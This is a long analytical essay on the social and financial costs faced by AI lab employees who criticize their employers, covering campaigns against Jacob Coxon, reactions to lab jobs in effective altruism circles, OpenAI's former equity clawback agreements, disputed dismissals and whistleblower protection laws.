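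People have also used the firm's client list against him because it includes Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the list also includes Timnit Gebru, who is dismissive of EA and of talk of extinction, so sharing a publicist is weak evidence of what a person believes.

### What Sacks and Goertzel get right

Sacks's best point is that a forecast differs from a disclosure. An employee who says her company hid a failed safety test gives investigators something to look for. Coxon gave them very little to look for. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Reporters who called him a whistleblower gave his prediction some of the authority of a leaked document.

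Coxon agrees with much of this. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers tell one another in private. But that was still a claim about the present, which other people could confirm or deny. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several of his colleagues confirmed that they fear something like this. Their agreement is good evidence of what they believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. One of the All-In hosts complained that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% made a gut feeling sound exact, and that was a fair criticism, since the figure is Hubinger's personal estimate.

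Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thinks the public heard a story about a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. But Coxon had held these beliefs before he ever trained a large model. If a person expected catastrophe before he joined, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw inside than the resignation of someone who arrived unworried.

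Coxon's account falls between the two. He was worried early on but assumed governments would slow things down if they had to. He says models then improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. His time at the labs therefore seems to have changed how soon he expected the danger, and perhaps whether he expected anyone to act, more than whether he believed the danger was real.

Both men also rightly want people to examine the financial interests involved. Ough describes the suspicion that public fear leads to regulation, which raises the cost of building a new model, so the companies that can already afford it never face serious competition. People who own shares in Anthropic and also fund groups that demand regulation could profit from the rules they ask for.

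If AI companies wanted to spread fear for profit, they would presumably encourage their staff to talk about extinction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi says that the labs discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and that Anthropic is especially restrictive. This objection to the theory is serious but not decisive, because Anthropic's leaders speak freely about the danger and might prefer to control the message.

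Even if the allegations of coordination were all true, the warning could still be sincere and correct. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. A nurse who thinks her ward is unsafe may call a union, a lawyer and a reporter before speaking publicly, and the ward may still be unsafe. Proof of coordination would have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine, though it would affect how much weight to give the thread's popularity and how far to trust Coxon's description of himself.

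### The tactics

Questioning a critic's motive is the easiest tactic, because everyone has some interest. Townhall asked what Coxon stood to gain. He had told Axios that none of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he would earn nothing by talking up the company's value. He still owns OpenAI shares, though, which could gain value if regulation protects the big labs, as one theory holds. A critic can avoid looking compromised by giving up her shares, but she may then look like a fanatic.

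Some attacks rely on guilt by association, which takes less evidence. Goertzel twice reminds readers that Sam Bankman-Fried came out of the same movement as Coxon, although he also says it would be unfair to blame all of EA for one man's crimes. He and others also emphasize Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly taken EA money. Guests at its rooftop parties included Logan Graham, then an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and now a senior figure at Anthropic. Such links are weak evidence, since the same reasoning would also connect Coxon to Johnson's Conservative government.

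Other attackers searched through his past. Schachtel zoomed in on a conference photograph, and the Capital Research Center went through old filings. The All-In hosts held his empty account against him and added that if there had been earlier posts, someone had erased them. Years of posts about AI risk would probably have counted against him too, by marking him as an activist. Accelerationists have also been targets of this tactic. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that the physicist Guillaume Verdon was running the best-known e/acc account under a pseudonym.

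Ridicule needs no research at all. The commentator Nathan Halberstadt wrote that Coxon came from "one of the most extreme parts of the EA cult". Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused him of having "laundered doomer narratives to the masses" on television. ("Doomer" is the usual mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and Coxon accepts it if it means someone who thinks we will die unless we change course.)

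Some of the ridicule is organized. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link two X accounts to Build American AI, a group that doesn't disclose its donors. The group is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by the AI industry. One account, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "Jonathan Doomer", posed as one of them and said he had quit his job to spread warnings. Both began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025.

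The second account is more troubling for lab employees because it poses as the kind of person they would become if they resigned and spoke out. It posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. People associated with the super PAC have blamed language like this for attacks on Altman's property. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people on the industry's side were paying for a fake critic who made real critics look dangerous.

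Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that has received money from Tallinn's fund, so he is not neutral either. He had earlier found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

Thayer, Sacks and Goertzel made no threats in their accusations against Coxon. It is unknown whether strangers threatened him in private, and people who receive threats often keep quiet to avoid attracting more.

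### Scrutiny or harassment

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has as much reason as anyone to dislike talk of slowing AI development, since his company sells the chips it depends on. He said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned Coxon's claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The criticism was harsh, but Coxon could answer all of it with arguments about AI.

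Thayer's thread is harder to classify. He had real and useful evidence of who shared the post and who funds them, but much less for his claim that the purpose was to help Democrats. Schachtel was checking a fact that Coxon had made relevant, and Coxon could refute him with one document if he was wrong. But Coxon has no way to disprove the suggestion that he joined Anthropic in order to leave it. Repeating such an accusation while conceding that it is unproven, as amuse on X does, sustains the suspicion without risk to the accuser.

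Most of the known attacks on Coxon were therefore scrutiny mixed with insinuation. Harassment usually involves repeatedly contacting or insulting someone after getting an answer, going after her family and friends, or publishing details unrelated to what she said. The Verge's account of Gebru's experience fits that description much better than the known attacks on Coxon do. But the worst harassment tends to happen in replies and private messages, which only the target reads in full, so Coxon's experience may have been nastier than the published accusations suggest.

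Few people on either side of this dispute seem equally curious about who paid for Coxon's publicity and who paid for "Jonathan Doomer".

### What the attacks cost him

The attacks did Coxon little measurable public harm. He gained hundreds of thousands of followers within hours. Within two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in London were proposing treaties and bans. Thezvi thinks that attacks on people who warn about AI are having "diminishing returns", and quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Thezvi sides with Coxon, and Shor measured interest in AI, not trust in Coxon. Still, the campaign to make people ignore the warning clearly failed.

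The attack may have worked better on a narrower audience. Thayer and Sacks presented the thread as a project of Democrats and would-be monopolists, which gave some conservatives who might have listened to a mathematician a reason not to. President Trump rejected calls to slow down, though he would very likely have done so anyway. Coxon also lost a chance to address All-In's listeners when he cancelled, and the Pirate Wires report gave people who already doubted him some evidence.

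He was unusually well placed to withstand this. He told TIME that he hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's group, and Sacks's disapproval would hardly hurt his prospects in that field. An engineer seeking a job at a start-up would have more to fear, because an investor who listens to All-In might decide that she wasn't worth the trouble.

A large audience also brings more abuse. If one view in 100,000 led to a hostile message (an invented rate, for illustration), Coxon's first post, with some 170 million views, would have brought him about 1,700 such messages, while Sharma's, with about 1 million views, would have brought about 10. Senators and executives can protect a critic's reputation, but he still has to deal with the messages.

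### Other employees who spoke out

Nobody else who left a lab in 2025 or 2026 is known to have faced a similar campaign. The closest comparison is Sharma's resignation in February 2026, after which strangers mostly mocked his prose. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team for the non-profit METR in late August 2026 and later wrote that "we may not survive" the race between the companies. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Their warnings resembled Coxon's, but there is no sign that anyone searched their old photographs.

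The campaign against Coxon reached two other people who had worked at labs. Sacks and Thayer treated Kokotajlo as part of the operation behind the thread, although he had left OpenAI two years earlier and had good reason to share a post that agreed with him. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when the All-In hosts cited his reply as a sign that something was wrong with the company. The hosts asked why Anthropic hadn't disowned such views, so the attack came close to posing a formal risk to his employment. Anthropic didn't disown them, but an employee at a lab with less sympathetic managers would have had to wonder whether their employer would.

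These few cases suggest that accelerationists and their allies respond more to a critic's influence than to the criticism itself. Coxon became a target once his thread was useful to legislators. Benton and O'Callahan, who said much the same to far fewer people, apparently did not. An employee who plans to resign with a short post can probably expect some mockery and then silence. But she can't choose how many people will read it, and Coxon says the response to his thread surprised him.

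## What social price do employees pay for staying and keeping quiet?

An employee who keeps her doubts about her lab to herself avoids the kind of attack Coxon faced, but some people may already think less of her for working there. In deciding whether to speak, she should compare what she would lose socially by speaking with what she already loses by working at the lab. Most lab employees probably lose almost nothing by working there, because few of their friends object to the work. People who came to a lab from EA or the rationalist community can lose much more.

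### Carlsmith and the "sellout" remark

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team investigating how advanced AI might go wrong. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, an outside critic, responded "Sellout" on X. She called his published explanation "grade A cope", meaning he was rationalizing.

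When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote publicly that the kind of technology it builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic could play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He joined anyway because he thinks labs can do some useful things that nobody else can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He wasn't sure that the company does more good than harm, but he thought his own work there could do good even if the company didn't.

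He also addressed several objections that someone like Elmore would raise. He accepted that his move might lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, and he published his reasons partly to limit this. He conceded that people may be less willing to speak out against Anthropic because so much of the safety community's talent now works there, and that he was adding to the problem. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He said that if he ended up unable to write as he wished, he would see it as a strong reason to leave.

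Carlsmith spoke frankly, but Elmore still disapproved, because the objection was to the job itself. An employee can't escape that kind of disapproval by criticizing her lab from the inside, because only leaving would satisfy the people who feel it.

One insult from one campaigner is a small penalty, and there is no sign that any friend dropped Carlsmith over it. But it did affect a journalist who later interviewed Elmore. He had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding for what seemed an anguished decision, and her post made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving.

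### Elmore's break with friends at labs

Elmore went further in a farewell post on EA's main online forum. "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends," she wrote, though they could still contact her if they wanted to pass on damaging information or needed help leaving. She said she would avoid parties where she had to be nice to lab employees. She also told her readers in EA, most of whom have never worked at a lab, that they should be ashamed of their complicity.

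The threat matters only to people who want Elmore's company, and carrying it out has hurt her too. She had been an EA organizer for a decade, first at Harvard and then at the research group Rethink Priorities. In another forum post, an appeal for donations, she said that campaigning for a pause had forced her to quit her job and eventually give up "all the comforts of a community I loved". She described EA as a kind of extended family that had made her choose between its members and doing the right thing. Shapira (2025), in *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me*, introduces a podcast interview with her by noting that her protests outside labs had strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety. Some of this loss was her own decision, since she announced the break herself, and it is hard to tell how many friends she would have kept otherwise.

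Her experience suggests why so few people follow her example. Someone who shames a friend for working at a lab immediately risks the friendship, while any benefit from the friend resigning is spread across everyone. One reader of the farewell post wasn't sure Elmore was right, but agreed with her that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons people in EA don't object more loudly to lab jobs.

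Another reader cited a survey of the forum's users in which 13% wanted AI that matches human abilities never to be built, 26% wanted a pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold made it necessary. If all of these people treated lab employees as Elmore does, an employee from EA could expect to lose more than half of her friends there. Nothing like that seems to have happened, so most people who want a pause evidently stay friends with lab employees.

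The 2023 Berkeley interviews suggest that some people may be a little less open with friends who work at AI companies. An employee can't see this loss, so it can't influence what she decides to do.

### Should a lab job affect a person's standing?

People in EA were arguing about this well before Carlsmith's move. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a forum post written after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX, began with a joke the writer had overheard at a Bay Area party, where someone teased a friend for selling out. The writer thought it fine to criticize organizations but wanted people to leave individual career choices alone unless asked. The post argued that outsiders can't see why somebody took a job, and that nobody knows which approach to making AI safe will work. After the first replies, the writer clarified that the plea covered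 only people who work on safety at the labs.

The writer "got lambasted" at another party for telling someone that they worked on AI, and had to explain quickly that it was nothing cutting-edge.

Many people who replied thought the proposed norm was bad. One argued that most of a person's effect on the world comes from their career, so it should affect their standing in EA. He would respect people less for making models more capable, and he didn't want them to be members in good standing unless they had a very good reason for doing that work. He judged safety staff less harshly, unless their work was called "safety" but mainly made the lab money. Another pointed out that a rule against judging individuals would also have protected FTX staff, where awkward questions might have done a lot of good.

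Even these critics mostly wanted people to voice their disapproval politely and in conversation. One reply described such a conversation with an Anthropic developer at an EA party. The developer worked on capabilities and put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and the reply's writer asked him what he thought about safety. For most lab employees who move in these circles, the social consequence of staying is probably an uncomfortable ten minutes at a party every few months, and few people would resign over that.

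### Dean Ball and the discount for employer

Lab employees can also lose credibility, because readers wonder whether an opinion is really the company's. Dean Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and then became a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026. He had announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and promised that nobody at OpenAI would approve his newsletter writing in advance.

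Eleven days later the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a powerful model that it planned to let anyone download and modify. Ball wrote on X that a world dominated by such open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", a remark that Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* also quoted. He guessed that the administration would decide that its best strategy was to make American companies nervous about using Chinese models. According to SmarterX, David Sacks asked whether Ball was confessing to a plan for regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called Ball AI's "supreme village idiot".

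Ball's job at OpenAI seems to have changed how people read him. thezvi says in *On Kimi K3* that Ball was making exactly this type of comment, in public and in private, before he joined. If so, his opinions hadn't changed, but readers could now attribute a motive to him. Sacks's accusation would have made much less sense against someone at a think tank.

But Ball already had enemies in the government, so the hostility can't all be due to where he worked. In February he had called the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk "a psychotic power grab", and Michael had helped make that decision. Officials are likely to insult a policy writer who insults them, wherever he works. An ordinary OpenAI engineer who posted the same thoughts about Kimi K3 might have had only a few sarcastic replies.

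Some of the discounting was also fair. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observed that many people who guide the discussion have an incentive to play down open models, and described Ball as personally supporting such models "but now works at OpenAI". Readers are entitled to know that, just as they are entitled to ask who funds a critic. Ball's employer should matter more when readers have to rely on his judgement, as with his forecast of where open models lead, than when they can check his claims, as with his list of government departments that had blocked Chinese AI.

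The hostility doesn't seem to have stopped Ball from posting. Around the start of August, people were arguing with a new tweet of his, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. But Ball writes about AI policy for a living and has a large audience. Carlsmith had foreseen that readers would scrutinize a lab employee's opinions differently, and that this could discourage the employee from speaking about a subject at all. An employee with less at stake in public debate could reasonably decide that speaking up isn't worth it.

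People should be less inclined to discount what an employee says when she criticizes her own lab, because she is speaking against her apparent interest. But those who believe labs profit from fear will treat even her warnings as marketing.

### Does shaming make people leave or dig in?

Elmore thinks that people who try to change a lab from within are quickly captured by it and then "rationalize together". If she is right, friends who treat the job as respectable make it easier for employees to stay, and friends who don't might help them see past the rationalizations. The opposite view is that employees who are insulted by outsiders will spend more time with their colleagues and become surer that the lab's critics are unfair.

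There is very little evidence that shaming has led anyone to leave a lab. None of the critics whose departures are best documented credits it. Vendrov talked to strangers before he resigned, but they exchanged ideas with him rather than reproaching him. Coxon stayed in pretraining after a friend urged him to leave it. Shaming may have had a slower effect on people who never wrote about it, and those who left quietly have no reason to explain themselves.

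The effect on bystanders is easier to see, as with the journalist who had second thoughts about Carlsmith. One reader of Elmore's appeal for donations thought her antagonistic tone attracted people who were already disillusioned with EA, and called her integrity a breath of fresh air.

There is more evidence that shaming backfires, though most of it comes from the experiments on moral rebels and on criticism from outsiders. Another exchange under Elmore's appeal is consistent with this. A commenter told her that she was pushing away people who could be sympathetic. She accused him of threatening not to care about a problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone else pointed out that the commenter had worked with a member of her own team on the case for grassroots lobbying, and was probably a supporter. The commenter ended by saying he had "truly hoped for better". He wasn't a lab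 employee defending his job, so the exchange shows only that shaming can alienate an ally.

Even if shaming works, it arguably works on the wrong people. It can only hurt employees who care what the safety community thinks, who are also the most likely to object when their lab does something reckless. If they leave, the lab can replace them with people who have never worried about the risk. The forum plea similarly argued that as long as capabilities teams exist, it is better for them to include engineers who are concerned about safety.

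Shaming people for where they work also gives them a reason to leave but not to speak up. Suppose an employee has 12 friends at her lab and 6 outside it who think nobody should work there. The chances in this table are invented.

| | Lab friends lost | Outside friends lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and says nothing | 0 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stays and criticizes the lab | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.6 |
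| Leaves and says nothing | 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Leaves and criticizes the lab | 12 × 0.25 = 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

She would lose three friends by leaving and speaking out, but she would lose 1.8 by staying and keeping quiet, so the difference is only 1.2. That supports Elmore's approach. But she would lose the fewest friends, 1.2 in total, by leaving quietly. Outsiders who want her to speak out would have to treat critics noticeably better than people who leave quietly, as the safety community did with Kokotajlo.

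### Who would lose and who might gain

An employee with no friends among the lab's opponents doesn't suffer socially for staying quiet, so nothing would offset the social harm she would face for speaking out. Most lab employees are probably in this position.

Employees who keep quiet don't stand out either. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the 1,386 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" were about 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. By that estimate, roughly nine in ten did not sign, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Hardly any of them probably had to explain why, unlike the few OpenAI employees who didn't sign the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

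This could change if many more people speak. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #189* that the wave of people voicing their fears was continuing, and that its opponents were responding with personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety. An employee whose teammates have all spoken publicly may find her own silence awkward, though if she speaks, she will have more attackers as well as more allies.

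The employees with the most to gain socially from speaking out are those whose friends outside the lab already disapprove of it and whose colleagues privately share their doubts. A safety researcher at OpenAI with many friends in Berkeley may fit this description. Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had all expressed alarm in public before OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI made no comment. This is the impression of a blogger who sympathizes with the three. Their colleagues may also have kept quiet to protect their own jobs, so their silence is weak evidence of how they treat the three in private.

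The safety community judges capabilities researchers more severely than safety researchers while they stay in their jobs, so capabilities researchers might gain more standing in that community by leaving. But they are also less likely to have close friends there, so its approval may mean little to them.

The people with the most to lose are probably those at Anthropic who came from EA, believe in the company's mission and have friends who believe in it too. Many will already have drifted away from anyone who thinks the company shouldn't exist. Those old friends might welcome a critic back, but after several years apart she can't count on it, and criticizing the company would risk her friendships with the people she sees every week.

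## How do the social costs compare with the risk to job, pay and equity?

Losing their job and shares would hurt some lab employees far more than anything their friends could do, while others would suffer far more from how their friends treat them. Which matters more depends mostly on how long a person has worked at the lab and where her friends work.

Labs pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. An employee earns this equity gradually, a process called vesting. What has vested belongs to her, at least in principle, but she forfeits the rest if she leaves. Companies often set a cliff, a date before which nothing vests. Two employees who publish the same criticism, one in her fourth month and one in her fifth year, could therefore lose very different amounts.

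### Leaving before the cliff

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there were due to vest, though he kept his OpenAI equity. Axios' *Scoop* gives no figure for the shares he gave up, but contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

Coxon forfeited the shares by leaving, not by criticizing the lab. A colleague who quit the same week for an unrelated reason would have lost the same shares. Equity puts more pressure on an employee who wants to criticize the lab and stay, because she would lose all her unvested shares if she were dismissed.

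### The exit agreements of 2019 to 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened equity that employees had already earned. According to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

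The threat came in a separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes. Departing staff had to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", meaning their equity. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but Daniel Kokotajlo's paperwork also contained a promise not to disparage the company.

Kokotajlo understood from the documents and from his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity if he refused. According to his statement, which thezvi reproduces, he and his wife thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak mattered more. He told the company he considered the policy unethical, and it accepted his decision. William Saunders left while the policy was still in force, so he presumably faced the same terms. The secrecy clause may explain his "no comment" about why he resigned.

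After Vox published the story, Sam Altman apologized on X, Gizmodo reported. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he hadn't known about the clawback threat and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But documents that Vox published a few days after Altman's post showed Kwon's signature on the separation letter. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Piper found that these gave OpenAI very wide power over that equity, according to Business Insider. The signatures don't prove that either man understood what departing staff were facing, since executives can sign long documents without reading every clause, but they make it harder to call the policy someone else's drafting mistake.

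OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares for refusing to sign. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that by June the company was removing some of the harsher language from its agreements and had set up an anonymous hotline for staff. thezvi objected at the time that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old clauses, which is weaker than cancelling them.

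The clawback threat has ended, and none of the prominent critics who left a lab in 2026 is known to have faced one. But employees still have confidentiality duties, and their employers can still dismiss them.

### Dismissal

An employee who resigns can choose a date after their equity vests, but a fired employee can't. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, shortly before his first equity, worth close to a million dollars, was due to vest. He says the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

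OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information. He says he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what was confidential, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He says the real cause was a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models and research secrets. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. When the company fired him, he says, someone told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired instead of warned again.

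Only Aschenbrenner has given a detailed account. thezvi believes much of it, and noted that OpenAI still had not denied it more than a week after Aschenbrenner made it public. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company that is annoyed with an employee and searches all of his messages will often find a real but minor breach.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 are in a similar dispute over whether the researchers mishandled information. An employer can make this charge more easily against people with many friends in the field, because a researcher who discusses her work every week with housemates at other organizations will eventually say something that a lawyer could call a leak.

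Employees seem to have understood the danger in 2024. Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter that June, and all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only current lab employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

### Joshua Achiam, who objected and stayed

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It had also campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and the subpoena demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at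 least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics, and that subpoenas are routine in litigation.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly the same day in a personal capacity. He began by saying he was writing at "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He accepted that Musk was out to get the company but said that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The fuller text in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* warmly praises his colleagues, and he called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for standing up to the exit agreements.

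Achiam was not a regular critic of his employer. In 2024 he had told the signers of the "right to warn" letter that they were making a serious error. He said lab leaders had always tolerated employees worrying about AI in public, as long as nobody gave away confidential information, and his own thread gave none away.

OpenAI didn't fire Achiam. Kwon wrote that staff were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company. About four months later, OpenAI disbanded Achiam's seven-person team and made him "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calls the new post nominal and says he no longer had the power to review products before launch. OpenAI said the team's members were still doing similar work. In July 2026, Achiam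 announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years. He gave no particular reason and said he had been considering it for a long time.

The evidence that he was punished is weak, though the sequence could be read that way. The reorganization also affected teammates who had not written the thread, and he kept a senior title for months afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him with the heads of ethics and of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams, all of whom left at around the same time. One thread about subpoenas can't explain all of those exits, so it may not explain his.

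He named the risk to his career but said nothing about friends. Outside the company he gained standing, even with people who disagree with him about AI. thezvi wrote that "we all" owed him a large debt of gratitude, although a few commentators thought he deserved no credit for saying something so obvious. It is not publicly known how his colleagues treated him in private.

The subpoenas also gave ordinary employees a reason to be careful about what they tell friends outside the company. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his messages with former employees, and Nanda pointed out that people who had spoken to Encode in confidence would not want OpenAI to read what they wrote. Encode refused to hand anything over, and Kwon said lawyers normally narrow such broad requests. Still, an employee who texts her doubts to a friend at a non-profit can't be sure that nobody else will read them.

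### Whistleblowers in other industries

Two American researchers, Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, surveyed 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. In an interview with Joshi (2005), *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, Rothschild said 69% of the whistleblowers who reported internally, and 84% of those who reported externally, were fired or pushed into resigning or retiring. Two-thirds suffered severe financial decline, and 53% said their family relationships were harmed.

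The survey also measured how coworkers behaved. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people thinking of speaking out, lists what appear to be the survey's results: 69% lost their jobs, 69% had trouble with coworkers, and 64% were blacklisted. The guide credits a law journal, not Rothschild and Miethe. Its figure for job loss matches Rothschild's figure for internal whistleblowers, so the list probably leaves out people who went to outsiders. If it included them, the share who lost their jobs would be above 69%.

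In these figures, trouble with coworkers is about as common as losing the job, but Rothschild found her whistleblowers among nearly 1,000 people who had called a support line after a magazine article advertised it. Whistleblowers whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem had little reason to call. Suppose that only 10% of whistleblowers lose their jobs, and that half of those call the line, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 whistleblowers, 50 of the 100 who lost their jobs would call and about 22 of the other 900, so 69% of callers would have lost their jobs. These rates are invented, but they show that a prospective whistleblower can't use the survey to estimate her own risks.

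*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, which started from a workplace instead of a support line, found much less shunning. It uses data from military and civilian employees of a large American base. Even among people who reported some retaliation, 11% said that coworkers had stopped socializing with them and 15% said they had received a poor appraisal, according to a summary by INFORMS, which published the study. The base is an imperfect comparison for AI labs, because its civilian staff are harder to dismiss than a start-up's and many of the wrongs they reported, such as waste and mismanagement, would be unlikely to make the news.

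Social penalties were about as common as official ones in both studies, though the samples differed. Neither study measured what happened to friendships outside work, where an employee who shares a house in Berkeley has most to fear. At the base, whistleblowers with less support from others in the organization suffered more retaliation, so having friends at work may protect a person's job as well as her mood. Women there reported more retaliation than men, and holding a powerful position did not protect them. Most of the famous lab critics are men, so their experience may be a poor guide for a woman deciding whether to speak.

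### Six points of comparison

| | Formal losses | Informal losses |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes them | The lab, through managers and lawyers | Friends, peers, funders and strangers, often without consulting one another |
| Size | Salary, plus equity worth anything from nothing to millions of dollars | Anything from an awkward dinner to a whole circle of friends, with no common unit |
| Likelihood | Certain for unvested equity if she leaves, uncertain for dismissal if she stays | Unknown, and probably very different from one circle to another |
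| Duration | Salary returns with the next job, but forfeited shares are gone | Online abuse may fade within weeks, while a broken friendship can last for life |
| Proof | Contracts and letters show what the lab did, though not always why | Usually nothing in writing |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay or a settlement, if a law or contract applies | Reconciliation, new friends or a well-liked person who keeps inviting her |

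The social costs overlap with the risk to job, pay and equity more than they seem to. A manager's opinion of a critic tends to spread. A commentary in HuffPost argues that if an organization's formal or informal leaders go after a whistleblower, its members will follow. It also counts refusing to work with whistleblowers, or to hire them, as a severe form of retaliation. If an engineer at another lab rejects a critic's application because he finds her disloyal, his informal sanction also costs her a salary.

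It can be hard to prove that criticism led to a dismissal or the end of a friendship. Aschenbrenner was dismissed, but the reason is disputed, as it is with many lost friendships. After a dismissal, lawyers can at least demand the company's emails.

The duration of the financial loss is harder to judge than it appears from the table, because shares can keep changing in value after someone gives them up. Coxon will have given up far more than he thought in September 2026 if Anthropic's share price multiplies, and very little if it collapses.

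### What a court can restore

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 at the end of September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

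A proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, says the bill would cover current and former employees, and that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government. Under the bill, a worker could report a security vulnerability or a safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and twice the back pay she was owed, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

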